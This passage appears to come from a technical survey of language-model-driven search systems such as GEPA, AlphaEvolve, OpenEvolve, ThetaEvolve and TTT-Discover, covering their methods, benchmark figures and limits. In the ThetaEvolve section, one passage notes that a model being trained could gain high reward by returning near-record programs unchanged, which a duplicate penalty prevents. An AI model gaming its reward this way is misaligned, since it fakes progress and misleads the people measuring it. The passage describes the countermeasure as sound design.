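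The fitted score can still mislead, because a numerical optimiser can settle on poor constants, especially inside a sine function, and give a correct form a bad score. A wrong form with many constants may also fit the data closely. Shojaee and colleagues therefore tested the final equations on data outside the range used for fitting, where they did much better than equations from conventional methods. In ablations, they found that the problem description, the use of programs, the feedback from data and repeated refinement were all essential.

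Low error is also weak evidence of discovery if the model already knows the equation. On a standard set of physics equations, the system reached low errors in fewer than 20 rounds. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of memorisation and wrote new problems for their main tests. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) later collected 239 tasks designed to be harder to solve from memory, and the best result at the time was 31%. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a review from August 2026, still described the problem as "far from solved".

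### Execution traces and written diagnoses

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combined several kinds of feedback in a system that mostly improves prompts. Here a candidate is a program that makes one or more model calls, each with its own prompt. The code around the calls stays fixed, and the search rewrites the prompts:

1. Choose a parent, and one of its prompts to change.
2. Run the parent on three training examples, recording the inputs, outputs and reasoning of the relevant model call.
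3. Have the evaluator return a score for each example and a text explaining it.
4. Show a model the current prompt, the traces and the evaluator's text, and have it write a better prompt.
5. Run the new version on the same three examples. If the average score hasn't improved, discard it. Otherwise, test it on a separate set of examples and add it to the archive.

In one task, the program answers questions by searching Wikipedia, summarising what it finds and searching again. A score of 0 could mean that the first search failed, the second search failed or the final answer was wrong. The evaluator's text lists the relevant documents still missing at each stage, which helps the model fix the right search.

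The starting prompt for the second search was a single line asking for a query. The evolved prompt adds instructions to look for what the first search missed and to avoid rephrasing the original question. It also contains an example about the population of Madeira in 2011, which probably came from a training question. Such details can be harmless, but a diagnosis based on three cases can put facts about one of them into instructions meant for all cases.

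With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average score on six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2. TextGrad, an earlier method that also revises prompts using written feedback, reached 59.1. Agrawal and colleagues gave TextGrad the same scores and nearly the same feedback as GEPA, so the feedback alone can't explain GEPA's lead.

On a small open model, Qwen3 8B, GEPA reached an average score of 54.9 after about 3,900 runs of the program per benchmark, while reinforcement learning reached 48.9 after 24,000. Reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics, with 38% against 32%.

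GEPA can improve code as well. In an early experiment, GPT-4o wrote programs for an AMD chip and revised each one up to ten times using compiler errors and performance measurements. The programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. Adding passages from technical manuals raised this to 16.33%, and GEPA reached 30.52%. GEPA's feedback could include manual passages chosen to match the error message, which gave the model advice on how to fix the error. But GEPA also added a search over prompts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the better feedback.

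### Keeping whatever is best on some example

A single average can hide useful differences between candidates. GEPA therefore keeps the separate score for every example and uses these to choose parents. Suppose there are three candidates and three examples:

| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 2/3 |
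| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0 |

GEPA first finds the best candidates on each example. A and C tie for best on the first, A is best on the second and B is best on the third. GEPA then removes any candidate that another one *dominates*, meaning the other is at least as good on every example and better on at least one. A dominates C, so GEPA removes C even though it tied for best on the first example. It then picks the parent at random from the remaining candidates, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which each is best.

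B stays in the search, although its average is lower than C's, because it does something on the third example that A can't. A later candidate might combine A and B. The idea comes from MAP-Elites, but GEPA uses the examples in place of features, so the user doesn't have to choose features.

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the rule removes a candidate only if another one solves all the same examples and at least one more. It draws the others roughly in proportion to the number of examples they solve, which is only a mild preference for the better ones. Noise can also keep a weak candidate in the archive, since one lucky answer may make it the best on some example.

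Agrawal and colleagues tested the selection rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, leaving the feedback unchanged. GEPA's rule raised the mean score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the candidate with the best average and 5.1 for choosing among the best four. About half of the gain on these tasks therefore depended on which candidate the model revised. On a test of following precise instructions, always revising the best candidate lowered the score from the starting prompts' 36.9% to 30.4%.

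## 2025: AlphaEvolve and the evolution of whole programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change many parts of a program at once. Most earlier systems evolved one short function, and GEPA rewrites prompts without changing the surrounding code. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models than FunSearch and puts far more information in the prompt. Its best-known result is a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with one fewer multiplication than a record from 1969.

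### Editing a whole file

AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code, whereas FunSearch changed a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. The user puts the comments `EVOLVE-BLOCK-START` and `EVOLVE-BLOCK-END` around each part that may change. A file can contain several of these blocks, and everything outside them is the skeleton. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a program that trains an image classifier. Its blocks contain the neural network, the training method and the range of settings to try, while the evaluator is outside them.

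Rewriting a long file for every small change would waste time, so the model usually replies with a list of edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the current program exactly and supplies a replacement. For the earlier example of two circles in a square, one edit could move the circles to the diagonal and calculate the best radius:

```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    return [(0.25, 0.5, 0.25),
            (0.75, 0.5, 0.25)]
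=======
    r = 2**0.5 / (2 + 2 * 2**0.5)
    return [(r, r, r),
            (1 - r, 1 - r, r)]
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

One reply can contain several edits, so the model can add a setting in one edit and use it in another. For very short programs, the user can ask for a complete rewrite instead.

### Longer prompts and staged tests

An AlphaEvolve prompt contains the parent program, other programs from the archive, their scores and often their output, whereas FunSearch showed the model only two earlier functions. The user can add equations, code or research papers. The user can also list alternative wordings for parts of the prompt, and AlphaEvolve picks among them at random to vary the prompts. Optionally, the model writes extra instructions for the prompt, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a separate archive.

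AlphaEvolve used two models to propose programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many candidates quickly, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. The archive combined islands with a method based on MAP-Elites.

AlphaEvolve can test candidates in stages, starting with small or easy cases. Suppose a full test takes an hour, and a one-minute test eliminates 90% of candidates. Testing 1,000 candidates then takes about 117 hours instead of 1,000. However, staged testing can discard a candidate that does badly on small cases but would have done well on large ones.

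An evaluator can also return several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results even when they cared about only one of them. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, so showing them to the model leads to more varied candidates. A separate model can grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity.

According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from the model where FunSearch needed millions. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who was generally sceptical of AlphaEvolve's results, called this improvement "remarkable and unexpected" in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025). Stronger models probably explain part of it. But a search with fewer samples can still take more computing. FunSearch allowed 30 seconds per cap set candidate, so a million candidates took at most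 about 8,300 hours. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 compute-hours on one candidate, and at that rate 5,000 candidates would take 500,000 hours.

### Programs that improve the best solution so far

For most of its mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved time-limited search programs of the kind introduced at the start, and each one tried to improve the best solution so far. One of these problems is about functions combined with themselves by an operation called convolution. In a simplified form, the task is to choose *n* heights *h*₁, …, *hₙ*, none of them negative, that make this score as small as possible:

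2*n* × max*ₖ* (Σ*ᵢ₊ⱼ₌ₖ* *hᵢhⱼ*) / (Σ*ᵢ* *hᵢ*)².

The sum in the numerator covers all pairs of heights whose positions add up to *k*, and the score uses the *k* with the largest sum. Three equal heights score 6 × 3/9 = 2. Heights of 2, 1 and 1 score better, at 6 × 5/16 = 1.875. The best known score, which used many more steps, was 1.5099.

AlphaEvolve had the model write programs that improve a list of heights:

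```
best = simple or random construction

for each candidate program:
    result = run the program for a fixed time, starting from best
    score  = quality of result
    if result is better than best:
        best = result
```

Novikov and colleagues used time limits such as 1,000 seconds. Early in a run, the most successful programs made large changes to a crude solution, while later ones made fine adjustments to a good one. The final construction therefore often came from several programs run in sequence. This approach reached 1.5053 on the problem above by May 2025, and later reached 1.5032 after researchers had described a known optimisation method in the prompt.

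The drawback is that a program's score depends on its starting point. A program found late in the search may get an excellent score for slightly improving an existing solution, yet be useless from a random start. Users who want a method they can apply elsewhere need to test the program from a random start.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. One of the improvements was on the kissing number problem, which asks how many unit spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions AlphaEvolve fitted 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. The proven upper limit is 868, so the true maximum could be much higher.

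### Matrix multiplication as a search problem

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices *A* and *B* in the usual way takes eight multiplications, two for each entry of the result. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Each of his products multiplies a combination of entries from *A* by a combination of entries from *B*. Two of them are

*a*₁₁ × (*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂)  and  (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂) × *b*₂₂.

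They add up to *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂, the top right entry of the result. The other entries reuse these products, which saves a multiplication.

Strassen's method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices this way takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For 56 years, nobody found a method of this kind that used fewer than 49 for ordinary numbers.

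The search for one amounts to splitting up a three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor. For 4 × 4 matrices, number the 16 entries of *A*, *B* and the result *C*. Let *Tᵢⱼₖ* be 1 if the product *aᵢbⱼ* is part of *cₖ*, and 0 otherwise. A method with *R* multiplications is then a solution to

*Tᵢⱼₖ* = Σ*ᵣ* *uᵢᵣ vⱼᵣ wₖᵣ*, with *r* running from 1 to *R*,

for all 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries of *T*. For each product *r*, the numbers *u* and *v* define the combinations of *A* and *B* to multiply, and *w* gives the amount of the product to add to each entry of *C*. The smallest possible *R* is the *rank* of the tensor.

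With *R* = 48, there are 3 × 16 × 48 = 2,304 unknown numbers. The starting program gave them random values and used Adam, a standard optimisation method, to reduce the difference between the two sides of the equation. The evaluator then rounded each number to the nearest whole or half number, so that a successful solution was exact.

AlphaEvolve evolved this optimiser. The evaluator ran each version from many random starts and returned the lowest *R* it reached for each matrix size, along with the share of starts that reached it. The share let the search measure progress even when the lowest *R* stayed the same. If one program reaches 49 on 30% of its starts and another on 10%, the first is probably a better parent.

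The program that Novikov and colleagues show was the product of 15 successive changes, including these:

- It adds random noise to the numbers, their gradients and the target tensor, which can help the search escape from poor solutions.
- It penalises numbers that are far from whole or half numbers. The penalty starts at zero and grows, so the program can find an approximate solution first and then one that survives rounding.
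- It discourages large numbers, with a limit that loosens and tightens every 2,000 steps.
- It sometimes replaces values at random when calculating the error.

The number of adjustable settings rose from 2 to 13. Most of these changes resemble standard tricks from numerical optimisation, but finding a combination that works can take people a long time.

AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes and failed to improve it for others:

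| Matrices | Previous record | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 by 3 × 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 93 | 93 |

For some sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program. The 48-multiplication method didn't need this.

### How much 48 multiplications are worth

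AlphaEvolve's 4 × 4 method uses complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Davis pointed out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications. On matrices of ordinary numbers, the method could therefore need from 50 to 144 ordinary multiplications, more than Strassen's 49.

A few weeks later, in June 2025, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* answered this objection with a version that uses only fractions. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still lists 48 as the record, with or without complex numbers, and describes the view that 48 is the minimum as "not widely believed". An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had found a method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

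Methods with fewer than 48 multiplications already existed for a different version of the problem. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* describes one from 1970 that needs 46. That method relies on *xy* equalling *yx*, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrices, so it can't work on blocks as Strassen's does.

A small saving matters for large matrices because a program can apply the method repeatedly to ever smaller blocks. With the 48-multiplication method, the work for *n* × *n* matrices then grows as *n*^2.7925, compared with *n*^2.8074 for Strassen's. But the new method needs more additions. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a version that takes about 9.875*n*^2.7925 operations in total, while a well-known variant of Strassen's method takes about 6*n*^2.8074. By this count, the new version needs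 fewer operations only when the matrices have more than 300 trillion rows. Versions with fewer additions would lower that threshold, but the result's value is mainly mathematical.

In theory, much faster methods exist for enormous matrices. Mathematicians write ω for the lowest possible exponent, and the best proven limit at the start of 2026 was ω < 2.371339. To lower this limit, researchers look for a large set of numbers that satisfies certain constraints. Any valid set gives a limit, and better sets give lower ones.

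Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the upper bound on the exponent to 2.371177. They first redesigned the optimiser themselves so that it could handle nearly 7 million numbers, up from about 25,000. AlphaEvolve then edited the redesigned optimiser. Each candidate ran for about five hours on one GPU and started from the best solution its parent had found. The researchers' redesign produced about 60% of the improvement and AlphaEvolve the other 40%. Afterwards, the researchers checked the solution in exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors. Work on the exponent continued in October with *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026).

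### Removing one part at a time

Novikov and colleagues tested the parts of AlphaEvolve on the matrix problem by removing them one at a time:

| Part removed | What the system did instead |
|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the starting program every time |
| Context | Left information about the problem out of the prompt |
| Evolved instructions | Used only the prompts people had written |
| Whole-file editing | Let the model change only the function that measures the error |
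| Stronger model | Used only one small model |

Every removal made the results significantly worse for the same amount of computing. On the kissing number problem, the researchers tested only the first two removals, and both also made the results worse. The results are averages over several matrix sizes or dimensions, with three runs of each.

Editing whole files helped, which fits the changes described above, as they were spread over the optimiser, the starting values and the error function. Using only a small model gave worse results, whereas in FunSearch larger models brought no benefit. AlphaEvolve works with longer programs and puts more information in the prompt, and a stronger model can make better use of both.

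The test without evolution is a form of best-of-N sampling, but it always began from the same crude program, so it doesn't show how well repeated sampling would do with a carefully written prompt. Other researchers tested that in 2026. Davis also asked how much human time and how many failed attempts the published successes had required, and requested a list of the problems on which AlphaEvolve had set no record.

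### Sixty-seven problems, with the failures

In November 2025, Georgiev and three colleagues answered part of this request. They described 67 problems, including ones they had tried only briefly, and reported failures along with successes. Two of the colleagues, the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, had suggested most of the problems behind the May discoveries. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average.

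They used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In *search mode*, it evolved programs that look for one good object within a time limit. In *generalizer mode*, it evolved a program that has to produce a good object for every size *n*. The evaluator tried each program on many sizes and averaged the results, which favoured general patterns over tricks that work for one size.

Generalizer mode produced new Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The aim is to make them as small as possible. The space here is finite: each point has three coordinates from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime, and arithmetic wraps around at *p*. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

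*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points, which is 53 out of 125 for *p* = 5. This slightly improved on the previous best. The researchers then gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived the formula and a proof. A third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

The same process did not fully work in four dimensions. AlphaEvolve found a construction and Deep Think produced a proof, but the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the researchers checked the proof by hand.

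### One hint about what is possible

A related problem shows how much the prompt can matter. In a Nikodym set, every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The goal is again to make the set as small as possible. In a plane with *q*² points, where *q* is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to build a Nikodym set that leaves out about *q*^1.5 points.

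Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about *q* log *q* points, up to a constant factor. The researchers repeated the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that a set of the known smaller size was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of *q*^1.5 points, and eventually it matched the known result. For *q* = 10,201, *q* log *q* is about 94,000 and *q*^1.5 is about 1,030,000.

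The hint gave a target but no method. It may have stopped the model from refining an approach that could never reach the target. It may also have helped the model recall the published construction, which would make the result less impressive. A user who doesn't know the best possible size can't give such a hint.

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. One example is the search for difference bases, which are sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} covers 1 to 6. A set's score is the square of its size divided by *n*, and lower is better. The record was 128²/6,166, or 2.6571. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat it without help, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers supplied code for a known family of constructions.

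AlphaEvolve sometimes did better with less information. When the researchers wanted a formula that worked for every size *n*, they showed it its best solutions only for small *n*. The resulting programs generalized better than those based on more data. Working on several related problems in one run also helped, because a search method that does well in several dimensions is likely to be useful in others.

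### Cheap models and parallel searches

Georgiev and colleagues used the convolution problem to compare an expensive model with a cheap one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. In 50 experiments with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. If the calls were of similar length, it was still roughly 8 to 15 times cheaper overall. Beating the previously published result cost only a few dollars.

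This problem was easy compared with others AlphaEvolve was used on. For Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. But using only expensive models sometimes gave worse results than including a cheap one, perhaps because a weaker model's suggestions are more varied.

The researchers also varied the number of parallel threads (searches that share their best constructions) from 2 to 20. With 20 threads, AlphaEvolve beat the old record much sooner but made more model calls in total. When several threads work from the same solution at once, they can't build on improvements the others haven't found yet.

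### Where AlphaEvolve fell short

On several problems AlphaEvolve did worse than existing methods:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality (higher is better) | 1.5080 | 1.5675 |
| Uncertainty principle for a function and its Fourier transform (lower is better) | 0.3216 | 0.3102 |
| Elementary lower bound on how common primes are (higher is better) | 0.938 | 0.993 |

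In the third case, the researchers had hidden the problem from the model. In the first case, hints based on a published construction raised the result only to about 1.533 in generalizer mode.

AlphaEvolve also failed to find counterexamples to several well-known conjectures. These failures are hard to interpret, since a true conjecture has no counterexamples. One of these experiments, however, revealed a mistake by the researchers. They believed they knew exactly which values satisfied an inequality about polynomials, and asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the other values. Its best polynomials did not rule out all of them. The researchers realised they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions and proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

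A poor result can also mean that a search stopped too early. On another convolution problem, where a higher score is better, a quick AlphaEvolve experiment raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 with a gradient-based method. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also began to use gradients and reached 0.961.

They conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas when nobody has yet spent the time to look for it. They don't recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight. Like FunSearch, it works best when the score can improve gradually. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better than a count of how many touched.

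### Data centres and training code

Google used an early version of AlphaEvolve to assign computing jobs to machines in its data centres. This is a form of online bin packing with two resources, processing power (CPU) and memory. If a machine runs out of memory, its remaining CPU is wasted. The evolved rule gives each machine the score

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

where *c* is the fraction of the machine's free CPU that the job would use, and *m* is the same fraction for memory. The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favours machines on which the job uses both resources evenly.

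Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 4 | 40 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |
| C | 20 | 40 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The rule ranks C first because it has plenty of both resources. It ranks B last because the job would use up half the processors and leave most of the memory idle.

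The evaluator was a simulator based on past workloads, and the engineers tested the rule on newer data before using it. The rule can't assign a job to an unsuitable machine, because it only ranks the machines left after Google's scheduler has filtered out unsuitable ones. Novikov and colleagues report that, in measurements after deployment, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. They chose it over a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it.

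AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel (a low-level program for a specialized chip) that multiplies large matrices when Google trains its Gemini models. The kernel splits each multiplication into blocks, and the best block size depends on the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing the block size. The search used half of the matrix shapes that Google's engineers worked with, and a final test used the other half. The kernel became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%, so the kernel probably accounted for about a twentieth of training time.

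Other results needed more human checking. AlphaEvolve made a widely used attention kernel 32% faster by editing code that a compiler had already optimised, and experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every input. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, though standard design tools later made the same simplification independently.

### From research project to product

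Google has since reported many more uses. In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues said that AlphaEvolve had cut the extra data that the Spanner database writes to storage by 20%, and the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. They also reported that it had improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. On a power grid problem, it had raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.

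These are the company's own figures, and the update gives few details of the baselines or the number of attempts. They are evidence that AlphaEvolve is useful on many kinds of problem, but they don't show how often it fails.

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers on 9 July 2026. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain that the customer supplies an evaluator and a starting program with the changeable parts marked. Google's service sends candidate programs to the customer's computers, which run them and return the scores. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, tested candidates on its Frontier supercomputer.

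Customers report searches of widely different sizes. The payments company Klarna explored nearly 6,000 candidates over three weeks and says it doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. The retailer Coolblue used about 200 iterations to reduce the error in its demand forecasts by more than 5%. At Old Dominion University, a search of about 500 evaluations rediscovered a model of ageing from the 1990s. The researchers say the search used no prior knowledge of the literature, but Gemini may well have seen it in training.

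### Systems research for a few dollars

Within weeks of the announcement, the developer Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve, an open-source system based on the same ideas, so researchers outside Google didn't have to wait for the product. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it and similar tools on 11 problems from computer systems research. Over a third of papers at leading conferences in that field are mainly about faster or cheaper algorithms, which are relatively easy to score because researchers often already have a simulator.

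| Task | Result | Iterations | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running jobs on cheap, interruptible machines | 7% higher savings than the best published method | 400 | 5 hours | up to $20 |
| Placing AI models on GPUs | 18.5% cheaper than the published method | 70 | 40 minutes | up to $5 |
| Transferring data between clouds | Same cost as the best published method | 100 | 1 hour | up to $5 |
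| Compressing a model's weights | Similar size, 14.2% worse at predicting text | 200 | 12 hours | up to $20 |

The times leave out the work of writing prompts and evaluators, which typically took a few hours to a few days.

The first task concerns spot instances, cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than normal ones but can disappear at any time. Each job has a deadline, and every switch to a new machine takes setup time. The best published rule compares a job's progress with a steady schedule and takes any available spot machine when the job falls behind. The job can therefore switch repeatedly between machines that disappear before doing much work. The evolved rule tracks how stable spot machines have recently been, and waits if they are unreliable and there is time to spare. Cheng and colleagues used 30% of the workload data during the search and reported results on the full set, which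 reduces the risk that the rule fits only the cases it evolved on.

Another task involved models made up of many parts, called experts, spread over several GPUs. Some experts get more work than others, so the system has to redistribute them as demand changes. The public starting program took 540 milliseconds because it placed experts one at a time in a Python loop. The evolved program sorts them by load and assigns them to GPUs in zigzag order. With loads of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 and three GPUs, the first three experts go to GPUs 1, 2 and 3 and the next three to GPUs 3, 2 and 1, so each GPU gets a load of 13.

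This took 3.7 milliseconds, compared with 19.6 for an unpublished program from a leading AI company. The paper's summary table gives a speed-up of 2×, but these times imply about 5×. The company's program used the same zigzag. Gemini had probably not seen that program because it was unpublished, so using the same zigzag is better evidence of discovery than rediscovering a published method would be.

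The evidence of discovery is weaker on a database problem, which was to order transactions so that they conflict as little as possible. Under the published rules, OpenEvolve started from random ordering and arrived at the best known algorithm, which Cheng and colleagues think was probably in the model's training data. When they gave the program all the transactions in advance and allowed it more time, OpenEvolve found an algorithm whose ordering let the transactions finish 34% sooner. But they compared it with an algorithm designed for the stricter rules, because they knew of no published method for the easier version.

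The choice of score also shaped the results. For a task that reorders tables so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation, the score was

0.5 × (share of text reused) + 0.5 / (1 + running time).

If the time is in seconds, cutting it from 3 to 1 adds 0.125 to the score, as much as reusing another 25% of the text. The evolved program was about three times as fast as the published one and reused a similar amount of text. A user who cared more about reuse would need different weights.

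Cheng and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what these tools can do, because students ran the experiments with different settings and little tuning. That may be true of the best achievable results, but the case studies describe individual searches and don't show how much the results would vary if a search were repeated. In a follow-up for SIGOPS, *Let the Barbarians In*, the team compared three open-source systems on ten problems and reported larger gains, including a 13-fold speed-up in load balancing.

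## From late 2025: models trained during the search and agents with tools

AlphaEvolve did not change its language models during a search. It stored results in an archive and passed them to the models only through the prompt. From late 2025, researchers departed from this design in two ways. Some trained the model while it worked on a single problem, so that its weights changed with every batch of results. Others kept the model fixed but used it as an agent that can run tests, read measurements and revise its code before submitting a candidate.

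### Training on a single problem

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds training to a loop based on OpenEvolve. At each step, the system draws 32 parents from an archive of up to 10,000 programs and asks the model for 16 new versions of each. It runs the 512 candidates, stores them, and uses their scores as rewards for reinforcement learning. Training makes a reply more likely if it scored above the average for versions of the same parent, and less likely if it scored below. The next step uses the slightly changed model.

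When a program's score is close to the record, most edits make the program worse, so a model can earn a high reward by returning it unchanged. The system therefore penalizes any candidate that duplicates a program already in the archive.

The table gives the average of the best scores from three runs. The models are small, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The convolution problems are the kind AlphaEvolve worked on, and the matrix problem asks for a 29 × 29 matrix with the largest possible determinant.

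| Problem | Model | Fixed model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 1.5B | 2.0991 | 2.3498 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 8B | 2.63595 | 2.63598 |
| Second convolution problem (higher is better) | 8B | 0.9418 | 0.9444 |
| Third convolution problem (lower is better) | 8B | 1.5491 | 1.5210 |
| Matrix determinant (higher is better) | 8B | 0.5515 | 0.5696 |

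The fixed models ran for more steps than the trained ones (600 against 200 for the small model, and 100 against 65 for the larger one). But a training step takes more compute than a step that only generates programs, so the comparison doesn't show that training is better for the same amount of compute.

Three further tests support the idea that the small model had learned something about improving programs. First, Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for producing a proper edit, whatever the score. On the third convolution problem, this model did no better than the fixed one, so learning the edit format can't explain the gain. Second, they froze a model trained on circle packing and started a new search with it. It improved faster than the original model and reached better scores. Third, the trained model also did better on average on problems it hadn't trained on.

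Third, they trained the model without an archive, so every attempt began with the crude starting program. This did worse than a fixed model *with* an archive. A single edit almost never turns the starting program into a very good one, so there were hardly any good attempts to learn from.

### One excellent solution

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average reward. That suits a chatbot, which has to answer many people, but a search for a record-breaking solution only has to succeed once. Suppose one model scores 0.8 on every attempt, while another scores 1.0 on 10% of attempts and 0.5 on the rest. The first has the higher average, 0.8 against 0.55, but the second has a 65% chance of scoring 1.0 at least once in ten attempts.

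Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, built this into the training objective. Their system, TTT-Discover, came out in January 2026. For attempts that start from the same parent, it tries to raise

log(average of e^(β*R*)),

where *R* is the reward and β sets how much the best attempts count. Dividing the result by β puts it back on the scale of the scores. With β = 2, the reliable model gets 0.80 and the erratic one 0.58, so the objective behaves much like an average. With β = 20, the erratic model gets 0.88 and wins.

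In training, the credit for one attempt is

e^(β*R*) / (average of e^(β*R*)) − 1.

Positive credit makes the attempt more likely in future and negative credit makes it less likely. Here are four attempts from one parent. The third column gives the credit under a standard method, which subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation:

| Attempt | Score | Standard credit | Credit in TTT-Discover |
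|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| B | 0.50 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| C | 0.60 | +0.30 | −0.38 |
| D | 0.70 | +1.51 | +2.14 |

The standard method encourages attempt C because it is above average. TTT-Discover discourages it, because a better attempt exists. (The real system compares each attempt with the average of the *others*, which gives D even more credit. It also has a penalty for moving too far from the original model.)

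The table uses β = 16.2. No single value of β worked well throughout, so the system picks a new one for each group of attempts. It raises β until the weights are as concentrated as they would be if half the attempts shared all the weight equally. Formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these weights and equal weights is then ln 2.

This keeps training going when improvements become tiny. If the four scores were 0.7500, 0.7500, 0.7501 and 0.7502, β would be a thousand times larger and the credits would stay the same. But if differences that small are just measurement noise, the system will train on that noise.

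### Choosing where to start again

TTT-Discover also needs a rule for choosing parents. Always taking the best program can trap the search, so the rule adds a bonus for programs it has rarely tried. Each program in the archive gets the value

*Q* + *c* × *D* × *P* × √(1 + *T*) / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the best score among the program's direct descendants, or its own score if it has none. *D* is the gap between the best and worst scores in the archive, and *P* is larger for programs that rank higher. *T* is the total number of times the search has expanded any program, and *n* is the number of times it has expanded this one or its descendants. The constant *c* was 1.

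Take an archive cut down to three programs, with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The search has expanded the first one eight times without getting past 0.8, and has never tried the other two:

| Score | *P* | *n* | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3/6 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 2/6 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1/6 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The second program becomes the next parent. The rule is a variant of one used in game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. Those programs average the results below each option, but TTT-Discover takes the maximum, again because only the best result counts.

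### Results and cost

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and trained only a small set of added weights. Each run had 50 steps of 512 attempts, for a total of 25,600 attempts. They reported results for every problem they tried, which makes the results easier to interpret than a list of successes.

| Problem | Best earlier result | 25,600 independent samples | TTT-Discover |
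|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First convolution problem (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second convolution problem (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
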